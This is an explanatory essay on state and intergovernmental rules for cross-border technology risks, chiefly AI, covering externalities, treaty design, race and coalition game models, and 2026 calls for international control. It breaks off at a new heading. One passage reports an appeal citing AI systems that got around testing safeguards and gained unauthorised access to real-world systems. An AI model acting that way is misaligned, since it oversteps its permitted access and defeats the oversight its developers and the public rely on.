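# The case for state and intergovernmental rules on technology risks that cross borders

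## How technology risks cross borders and who can make rules about them

A transnational technology risk is the possibility that a technology made or used in one country will harm people in others. Nuclear power, industrial chemicals, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) all carry such risks. Governments have responded with treaties, national laws that apply to foreign firms, and shared guidelines, and they have often left the matter to industry. Economists, lawyers and political theorists have long disagreed about which response suits which risk. AI has made this disagreement pressing again because a few firms in a few countries develop systems that people use almost everywhere.

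### Three ways across a border

Some harms physically cross borders. When a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe, to people who had no say in how Soviet engineers built or ran the plant. Travellers could likewise carry a pathogen abroad after it escaped from a laboratory. A neighbouring government can hand out iodine tablets or close its airports, but it has no power to inspect the foreign reactor or laboratory, so its own laws deal only with the consequences.

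Other harms spread through products, such as a chemical sold abroad or software put online, and reach wherever the buyers and users are. The receiving government has more power over these, since it can ban the import or fine the seller. That power shrinks when an AI developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody monitors its use. Even if a country bans the model, anyone there with an internet connection may still be able to download it. Models that stay on their developers' servers pose a different problem. Applications in healthcare, finance and education around the world rely on a small number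 of them, mostly from the United States and China, so one fault can appear in many countries at once.

In the remaining case, one country's weak rules can affect safety elsewhere even if nothing dangerous crosses the border. If a country lets its developers release AI systems after very little testing, developers elsewhere risk losing customers for every month they spend on tests, and their governments come under pressure not to let a rival take the lead. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off for both firms and countries, and add that it is most severe when a country believes others are taking no comparable measures. A mistaken belief about a rival would therefore have the same effect as a correct one.

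Experts rate this competitive pressure as a serious risk in its own right. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, with a chance to read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity, 3.49 on a scale that runs to 5. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6%, assuming companies and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those two outcomes are hardly equivalent, and Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, so the ranking is probably more useful than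 the percentage.

### The economic terms

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Fallout over a neighbouring country is an example. On a smaller scale, Bengio and colleagues describe the psychological and social harm to a victim when someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of them without consent. The developer doesn't pay for that harm, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Saeri and colleagues' panel judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks in general, but gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

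Within one country, a government can correct an externality with a tax, a liability rule or a ban, because the people who cause the harm and the people who suffer it live under the same law. When the harm crosses a border, no single government has authority over both groups. The victims do not vote in the country where the harm originates, so its politicians lose little by ignoring them.

A global public good benefits people in all countries, and none can be excluded from it. The standard example is the ozone layer, which filters harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the layer wherever on Earth they escape. A country that gives them up pays the full cost of its substitutes but shares the benefit with every other country, including free riders, which benefit from others' restraint while continuing to use the chemicals. When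 every government has an incentive to free ride, they face a collective action problem, in which each does best for itself by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The severity of the problem varies, since a large country may gain enough from its own restraint to act whatever the others do.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to where the rules are weakest. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares it to early merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax. Marwala expects some AI developers to avoid safety audits in the same way, and fears a race to the bottom, in which governments or firms keep lowering standards because they are afraid of losing business or position to rivals. The article gives no example of an AI developer that has moved for this reason.

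Regulatory arbitrage works only against certain kinds of rule. For example, a US firm can incorporate in Delaware, and so choose that state's rules on how shareholders and directors deal with each other, while doing most of its business in other states. It cannot choose its environmental or employment law this way, because those rules apply where it operates. An AI rule that applies where systems are developed gives firms a reason to move. If the rule instead applies where systems are sold, firms can avoid it only by giving up the customers there.

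### From company policy to treaty

A company's own policy is the weakest kind of rule. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Most of the plans rest on if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. Under OpenAI's framework, the company would halt further development at the highest risk tier until specified safeguards are in place. Such a policy binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can rewrite it. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A breach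 may damage the company's reputation, but it brings no legal penalty unless a law or contract makes the commitment binding.

A private standard comes from a body outside government, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It binds the firms that adopt it. A firm that breaches the standard can lose its certificate, or a customer whose contract requires the certificate. Governments sometimes write a standard into law, which makes breaching it illegal.

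Soft law consists of agreed principles, guidelines or standards that are not legally binding. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, runs one such reporting framework, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which at least 20 developers have published accounts of how they manage risk. Marwala attributes the influence of such frameworks to coordination and legitimacy. A government or firm that ignores one faces criticism and perhaps exclusion from the next round of talks, but cannot be taken to court for it. Soft law can also be tied to binding law. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, yet companies sign it partly because it helps them comply with the AI Act, a binding EU regulation.

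National law binds people and firms within a state's jurisdiction whether or not they agree to it, and the authorities can fine or prosecute violators or order a product off the market. It can also apply to foreign firms. The EU's AI Act, which operates inside the member states much as national law does, covers firms that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. But a national law cannot bind another government, and it is hard to enforce against a foreign firm with no staff, assets or customers in the country.

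A treaty fills part of that gap because it binds states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the basic rules. Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty in force in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented, so a free rider can stay out. If a party commits a serious breach, Article 60 allows the others, under certain conditions, to suspend or end the treaty. That remedy is awkward when the treaty protects a global public good, because a government that answers a neighbour's pollution with more pollution harms itself and uninvolved states.

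The first binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention requires states to adopt laws or other measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it leaves out much of what worries people about frontier AI.

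The convention's enforcement is light. Each party must report on its measures within two years and periodically after that, and a conference of the parties reviews progress and makes recommendations. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any of them can leave with about three months' notice. The convention will take effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state of the Council. The United States had signed but not ratified the convention, and China had not signed it.

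### Why AI governance has an international side

World leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues observe that firms often deploy an AI system in countries other than the one where they developed it, and that the harm may occur there too.

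They then name four difficulties that countries find harder to address without strong coordination: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity and a lack of interoperability. Capacity is uneven because some governments have far fewer people and resources than others for overseeing AI. A lack of interoperability means that incompatible national standards split markets or make safety measures less effective. This list is wider than the usual argument about races and free riders. For example, two governments with equally strict rules and no wish to undercut each other could still have incompatible standards.

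Bengio and colleagues do not go as far as recommending a treaty. Coordination has drawbacks, including reduced sovereignty and flexibility, and they leave open where it is needed and what form it should take. Before the February 2026 AI summit in India, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that he did not expect treaties to emerge there and that "international coordination can be informal".

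This view also has support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, describes the risks as partly cross-border and calls for international coordination. Such general agreement does not commit anyone to a particular rule.

### Four positions and five questions

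Advocates of joint rules between governments argue that states must agree on limits because no state can protect its people alone from harms and competitive pressures that start abroad. Advocates of national rules reply that governments can legislate now for their own territory, and that foreign firms will follow the rules of any market too large to abandon. Others prefer private standards and overlapping institutions, which can adapt faster than legislatures and need no single body in charge. Opponents of binding international control think the loss of freedom, experimentation and security would outweigh the reduction in risk. Some people combine these views. For example, someone may want national laws this year and a treaty in ten years, or oppose every treaty but welcome shared guidelines.

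Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

1. Does competition between firms and between countries really lower safety standards, or does it sometimes raise them?
2. Do treaties change what states do, or do states mostly sign what they already intended to do?
3. Can governments act before a technology, and the rules around it, have become too costly to change?
4. Can outsiders check whether a state or company is keeping its promises, and make it pay if it is not?
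5. Who writes the rules, and do they protect the public or the firms and countries that are already ahead?

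## The case for rules agreed between governments

The argument for joint rules has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Part of the harm falls abroad, so each state protects people less than it would if it counted the foreign victims.
2. Competition punishes whoever is careful alone.
3. No single state can secure the result, because it has no authority over what other states allow.
4. Only states can bind everyone on their territory, and only states can bind one another.
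5. Therefore states should make the rules jointly.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone could accept all four premises and still think that a treaty would do more damage than the technology. The argument also needs the premise that joint rules would prevent more harm than they cause, and opponents of binding international control mostly dispute that one. Advocates of national rules deny the third premise because they expect foreign firms to follow the rules of a large market. Advocates of private standards and overlapping institutions deny the fourth because standards bodies and large buyers also bind firms. Critics in several camps dispute the second because a careful firm might win customers by being careful. Hardly anyone denies that some harm crosses borders, though people disagree about how much.

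In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues support the first three premises with facts about the AI industry. Running a model takes far less computing power than building one, so a firm or government that obtains a trained model can use it almost anywhere. Someone could also use AI to design a chemical or biological agent in one country and release it in another. Trager and colleagues conclude that country-by-country regulation would leave some places with too little protection and others with rules that do not fit together.

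That conclusion is weaker if nearly all the dangerous systems come from two or three countries, whose governments could then do most of the regulating themselves. Trager and colleagues say the future distribution of AI capabilities is uncertain, but they think people in many states will probably gain access to systems capable of serious harm.

### Why neither of two countries acts

Suppose two similar countries, A and B, can each adopt a safety measure. The measure costs the adopting country 3 and prevents harm worth 4, half of it at home and half abroad. It is therefore worthwhile for the two countries taken together. But a country that adopts it alone also loses 2 in business to the other, whose firms do not bear the cost.

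If neither country acts, each ends with 0. If both act, each pays 3, gains 2 from its own measure and 2 from its neighbour's, and ends with +1. No business moves, because firms in both countries face the same costs. If only one country acts, it pays 3, gains 2 from its own measure, loses business worth 2, and ends with −3. The other pays nothing, avoids harm worth 2, gains business worth 2, and ends with +4.

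| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | A +1, B +1 | A −3, B +4 |
| **A does not act** | A +4, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

If B acts, A gets +1 by acting and +4 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets −3 by acting and 0 by holding back. Holding back is better by 3 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B is in the same position, so both hold back and get 0, when they could have had +1 each by acting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

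In this example, either of the first two premises is enough to produce the dilemma. Without the business loss, a country that acts alone still pays 3 for a benefit of 2 at home, so it holds back. If the business loss remains but all the harm of 4 falls at home, a country that acts alone gets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so it holds back to protect its industry. In this second case, however, the dilemma disappears if the business loss is less than 1, because the country would gain from the measure even if its neighbour did nothing. The argument from competition therefore depends on how much business a careful country loses, which is an empirical question.

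### How a race reduces safety

The example leaves out that real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice mathematically, with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

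A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, a weak team can rarely overtake a strong one by cutting precautions. If µ is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on who takes fewer precautions, so the teams take none.

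Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/µ.
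- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. It loses ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety where the gain and loss are equal, which gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, two teams would each choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. Five teams would each choose s = 1/5, which raises the chance to 80%.

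Teams behave differently when they know more. If each knows only its own capability x, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful, with s = x/(en − e + 1) up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its precautions until the second team has nothing to gain from chasing it. That happens at s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap in capability between the two, again with a maximum of 1. Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

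| What the teams know | Chance of disaster when µ is low | Chance of disaster when µ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Own capability | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ < e | (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ/(e(n + 1)) + 1 |

With µ = 2, the formulas give these figures:

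| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, when the importance of skill (µ) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

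The third result, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, is that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does one that knows it is weak. When skill matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than private information, though knowing nothing is still safest.

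In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, so openness could make matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to total ignorance at the time, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with each new AI system and know much more about where they stand. But the 2013 model covers only knowledge of capability, among teams that have agreed on nothing. Knowing that rivals are keeping to an agreed level of safety could reduce the danger. However, an inspector who examines a company's safety tests will probably also learn how capable its systems are.

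In the model, teams risk a disaster even though all of them would suffer from it, which supports the second premise. The model also leaves out losses to people outside the race, so a society that counted them would want even more safety than the teams do. But the model has a single race with a single winner. A real company that releases its system two months after a rival can still sell it, and may sell more if customers trust it, so the pressure to cut corners is likely to be weaker than in the model. The percentages therefore don't estimate the actual risk from AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing technology and building trust, and say that teams which coordinate could agree to leave the equilibrium.

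### What an agreement has to change

A promise alone doesn't change the incentives of the two countries in the earlier example. If A and B both sign a declaration that they will act, each still gains 3 by breaking it.

The two governments may not need a treaty if they face the same choice every year. A could act for as long as B does and stop for good if B stops. If B cheated, it would get 4 once and 0 every year after that, instead of 1 every year. B has no reason to cheat if it values next year's gains at three-quarters or more of this year's, because getting 1 every year is then worth at least 4. Two patient governments that can see what the other is doing could therefore protect both populations without a formal rule. But this depends on having further rounds, so the threat to stop cooperating next year means little if the harm is large and irreversible, or if a government thinks that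 a single win in a technology race would be decisive.

An agreement can also change the payoffs directly. Suppose that any country that acts imposes a trade penalty of 4 on a country that does not, at no cost to itself. The country that holds back while the other acts now gets 4 − 4 = 0:

| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | A +1, B +1 | A −3, B 0 |
| **A does not act** | A 0, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

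If B acts, A now gets +1 by acting and 0 by holding back, so it acts too. If B does not act, A still gets −3 by acting and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. "All act" and "none act" are both stable, because neither country can do better by changing course alone. Any penalty above 3 has this effect. The countries' interests no longer conflict, since both prefer the outcome in which both act, but they lack confidence in each other. If A thinks B will act with probability p, acting gives A an expected p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, and holding back gives it 0. A should therefore act only if it is more than 75% sure that B will act.

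Minimum-membership clauses deal with this doubt. If the treaty takes effect only once both countries have ratified it, A can ratify without risking −3. If B stays out, neither country has any obligations and A remains at 0. If B also ratifies, A gets +1, and the penalty then discourages both from leaving. A therefore no longer needs to be 75% sure that B will ratify.

A clause that delays a treaty until enough countries ratify it helps only if the required group is large enough, and includes the right countries, to make joining worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, required eleven ratifications from states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no trade penalty and needs only five ratifications to take effect, which gives governments little assurance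 about what the main AI-producing countries will do.

### Why agreements tend to be small or shallow

Agreements among more than two countries raise a new problem, which the economist Scott Barrett analysed in the 1990s, mainly for environmental treaties. Because states can stay out of a treaty or leave it, Barrett asked which agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by keeping the agreement than by leaving it. In a stable agreement, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

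Suppose ten identical countries can each adopt a measure that costs the adopting country 2.5 and prevents harm worth 1 in each of the ten. If all ten act, each gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. A country acting alone would get 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so none does. Two acting together would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which is still a loss. Three would each get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so a treaty among three is worthwhile. If one of the three left, the other two would stop acting too, and the leaver would fall from 0.5 to 0, so all three stay.

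Now suppose a fourth country joins. Each member gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. But a member that leaves gets 3 without acting, because the other three still find it worthwhile to act, so it leaves. The only stable treaty has three members, and the seven free riders each get 3, more than the countries that protect them. Together the ten countries gain 22.5 of a possible 75.

The stable treaty gets smaller when each measure prevents more harm. If each measure prevents harm of 2 in every country instead of 1, two countries are enough to make acting worthwhile, since each gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. A third member would get 3.5 by staying and 4 by leaving, so the treaty shrinks to two members even though the benefit of full cooperation grows to 17.5 per country. Barrett found the same pattern in a more general model, where self-enforcing agreements have many members mainly when cooperation adds little to what countries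 would achieve without it.

Negotiators can get every country to join by asking for less. If a measure costs each country 0.9 and brings it a benefit of 1 at home, all ten will sign a treaty requiring it, but they would have adopted it anyway. Somewhat more demanding treaties can keep many members through reciprocity, because a threat to suspend a modest measure is believable. A threat to abandon a vital measure is much less believable, because the countries that carried it out would hurt themselves badly. Barrett's theory therefore predicts that treaties will either have few members or require little, unless something changes the payoffs.

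Trade restrictions, like payments, can change the incentives of reluctant countries. In the ten-country example with the original measure, if each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.6, an outsider facing three members gets protection worth 3 but loses 1.8 in trade, which leaves 1.2. Joining would give it 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so it joins. The restrictions then cost the six remaining outsiders more, and they join too. Once all ten are in, a country that left would fall from 7.5 to 9 − 5.4 = 3.6. The process needs three members to start, because with two, an outsider would have 0.8 and would get only 0.5 by joining.

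The example leaves out what trade restrictions cost the countries that impose them. A small group of members might decide that punishing a large trading partner is not worth that cost, and the partner might expect that.

The theory is hard to disprove, because when a treaty attracts almost every country, a defender of the theory can always say that the treaty required little or that its negotiators had changed the payoffs. The theory also treats countries as identical, which is a poor description of AI. A few states are home to nearly all frontier developers, so even a small treaty among those states could cover most of the danger. But they include the United States and China, and enmity between the two, in the race model's sense, is high.

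### Certifying countries instead of firms

Trager and colleagues propose a way to change the incentives around AI. States would set up an International AI Organization, which would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI and check whether each state's regulation meets them. It would certify jurisdictions, meaning states with their laws and regulators, and those regulators would license and inspect firms.

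Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Participating states would ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified jurisdiction had been used anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. The proposal covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work.

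Trager and colleagues model their proposal on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. All three set standards that national authorities apply to airlines, shipowners or banks. If a country's authorities fall short, other states can, for example, limit its airlines or scrutinize its banks more closely. Trager and colleagues prefer this arrangement to one based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends its own inspectors into nuclear facilities. States with leading AI companies would worry that foreign inspectors might steal trade secrets, and domestic regulators can react faster when a firm breaks the rules.

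Sanctions usually require states to act together, but each state would rather leave them to others because they cost money and annoy trading partners. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a state should have to write the import and export bans into its own law to be certified. A state that failed to enforce the bans would then risk losing its certificate and becoming a target itself, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcement.

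Trager and colleagues also suggest that countries without an AI industry might join because they would get protection and continued access to AI markets, and because the organisation could monitor firms for governments that lack the staff to do it. A smaller group of states could start the system and admit others later. The ten-country example suggests that this can work if the first group is large enough for its trade restrictions to hurt.

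A ban on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chain could cover most of a country's exports, since software firms, designers and manufacturers everywhere now use AI. Customs officers would have trouble telling which model was used to design a car part. Banning everything would be such a large penalty that few governments would dare to use it against the United States or China. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a state could avoid the rules by moving a risky civilian project into its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that progress on military AI would be slower and that most frontier development takes place in private companies.

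### Governments that call for joint rules

In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It makes three requests:

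- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise.
- Members of the United Nations should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

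The President of the Republic of Finland's Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch on 21 September, including Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. The appeal remains open to other leaders.

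The governments on the launch list come from several continents and have quite different political systems, which suggests that concern about frontier AI extends beyond Europe. But the list did not include the United States or China. The appeal also contains no penalty, so it does not change the payoffs described in the two-country example. It could still help by making governments more confident that others would join a later agreement.

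A smaller group went somewhat further in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is the third premise almost word for word. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Companies would follow safety standards overseen by national authorities, with independent evaluation, a division of labour close to the one Trager and colleagues recommend.

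The two official versions of the declaration differ on one point. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version has the same sentence without the word "verification". The omission may be just an editing slip, but verification is one of the hardest things for governments to agree on.

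### Campaigners and companies

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They asked governments to agree on such prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. The launch announcement cited earlier agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents, and named more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as supporters. The campaign now has the support of over 300 prominent individuals and over 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, several leading Chinese researchers, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

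The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples of possible red lines without endorsing any particular one. States could forbid AI systems to make nuclear launch decisions, a principle that the United States and China have already accepted. They could also ban the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers think red lines are feasible because they represent the minimum that states can agree on, and rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would affect them all.

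Barrett's theory gives reason to expect broad support for such prohibitions and to doubt that they would change much. A government gives up little by promising not to give a computer control of nuclear weapons if it never intended to. A ban on releasing dangerous cyber agents would require a larger sacrifice, because a developer might have to delay or withdraw a profitable product, and governments would then have the familiar incentive to wait for others to act first. Even a promise that demands little might be a useful starting point, since it would give states a common definition of a violation.

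Some of the companies that would have to obey the rules have also asked for them. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, so that safety research and society's defences could keep pace. OpenAI's reason was that the incentives from commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Anthropic had written a week earlier that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. Anthropic pointed to internal evidence that AI models were beginning to help build their successors. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said earlier in the year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone.

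In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request, signing a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

These statements are some evidence for the second premise, because they come from people who make the decisions in question. But they are also convenient, since a company that simply preferred not to slow down would also say that it could not do so alone. A company gives up nothing by calling for an international body while no such body exists. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to appear responsible without promising to earn less.

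Companies can also gain from the rules themselves. Large developers can afford tests and audits that would strain a small rival, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve the leading companies' advantage. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to AI technology. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he presents it as a way to keep any single country from dominating AI. Access to the best models would be a strong incentive to join, much like the trade measures that Trager and colleagues propose. The forum would also bring customers to American developers, and countries without their own frontier models would depend on a body led by their supplier's government.

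A rule can be good even if a company benefits from it. Self-enforcing agreements depend on the parties having a reason to keep them, and a treaty that every developer hated would be harder to pass and enforce. A company's willingness to accept rules that put it at a disadvantage is more informative than its support for rules in general. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if its own models then improved more slowly. That would be a real sacrifice, but OpenAI would make it only after governments had agreed on such an approach.

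## Why states: stable and fair conditions as a public task

The leading AI developers could in principle sign a contract with each other to hold back any model that failed a safety test, so that none would lose customers to the others by being careful. But such a contract might breach competition law, and it would not bind a developer that refused to sign. Supporters of public rules argue that governments can do things that private agreements usually cannot: compel unwilling firms to comply, make competitors bear the same cost, let investors and citizens know what to expect over the long term, compensate people who lose out, and answer to the people exposed to the risk.

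### Compulsion and equal costs

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou compared what an investment earns for the investor with what it yields for everyone. The two differ whenever the investment has an externality. One of Pigou's examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and plants and made townspeople pay for extra washing and artificial light. The factory and its customers have no reason to change their contract, because neither bears the cost. Pigou thought the state could correct this by taxing harmful activities and subsidising beneficial ones.

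Suppose a tonne of smoke does harm worth 8 and most factories can prevent it for 5. Without a tax, a factory that fits a filter pays 5 while its competitors pay nothing. With a tax of 8 per tonne, the filter is cheaper for the competitors too, so the careful factory no longer loses customers. A factory that could filter only at a cost of 12 would pay the tax instead, which is better because preventing its smoke would cost more than the harm. Competition is fair only if the tax is compulsory for everyone, since a large competitor that escaped it would again have lower costs than the rest.

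Pigou used farm tenancy to show why goodwill is not enough. Tenants who improved their land risked losing the value of the improvements when they left. Many landlords chose not to take advantage of this, and in Belgium custom prevented it almost everywhere. But Pigou argued that if people could count on such restraint, nobody would have needed the long series of laws on compensation for tenants. Parliament passed one in 1875 that let landlords and tenants opt out by contract, and another in 1883 that forbade opting out.

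Ronald Coase attacked Pigou's approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If bargaining is easy, the people who suffer from the smoke can pay the factory 6 to fit the filter, and both sides gain without any tax. Coase also thought economists ignored the costs of government action. AIER, an American free-market institute, calls this critique strident and credits Pigou with "no illusions" about how hard it is for states to act correctly. Bargaining works best when the victims are few, know who is harming them and can enforce a deal. Those conditions rarely hold when millions of people in other countries face a small chance of a disaster.

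Some problems need a plan as well as a price. Pigou thought separate speculators would no more produce a well-planned town than separate artists, each painting one square inch, would produce a good picture, so an "authority of wider reach" had to step in. He meant town councils, but advocates of joint rules see national governments in much the same position as the speculators.

### Lasting expectations

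When a rule requires a company and its rivals to have secure laboratories, the company is more likely to pay for one if it expects the rule to last. Pigou described how insecurity about the future discourages investment. Under the charter of the Berlin tramways, the poles, wires and other property in the streets passed to the city without payment when the contract ended, so the company had less and less reason to invest as that date approached. Farmers near the end of a lease likewise took so much out of the soil that yields fell for years afterwards. One proposed remedy was to begin renewing such contracts 15 or 20 years before they ran out.

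A company can change its safety policy whenever it likes, whereas a law usually takes longer to change and a treaty longer still. Laws and treaties therefore usually give people more stable conditions to plan around, but not always. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, so its membership was a poor basis for planning a power station. Durability is also a disadvantage when a rule is bad, because the government will keep it for longer.

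### Protecting people from the market

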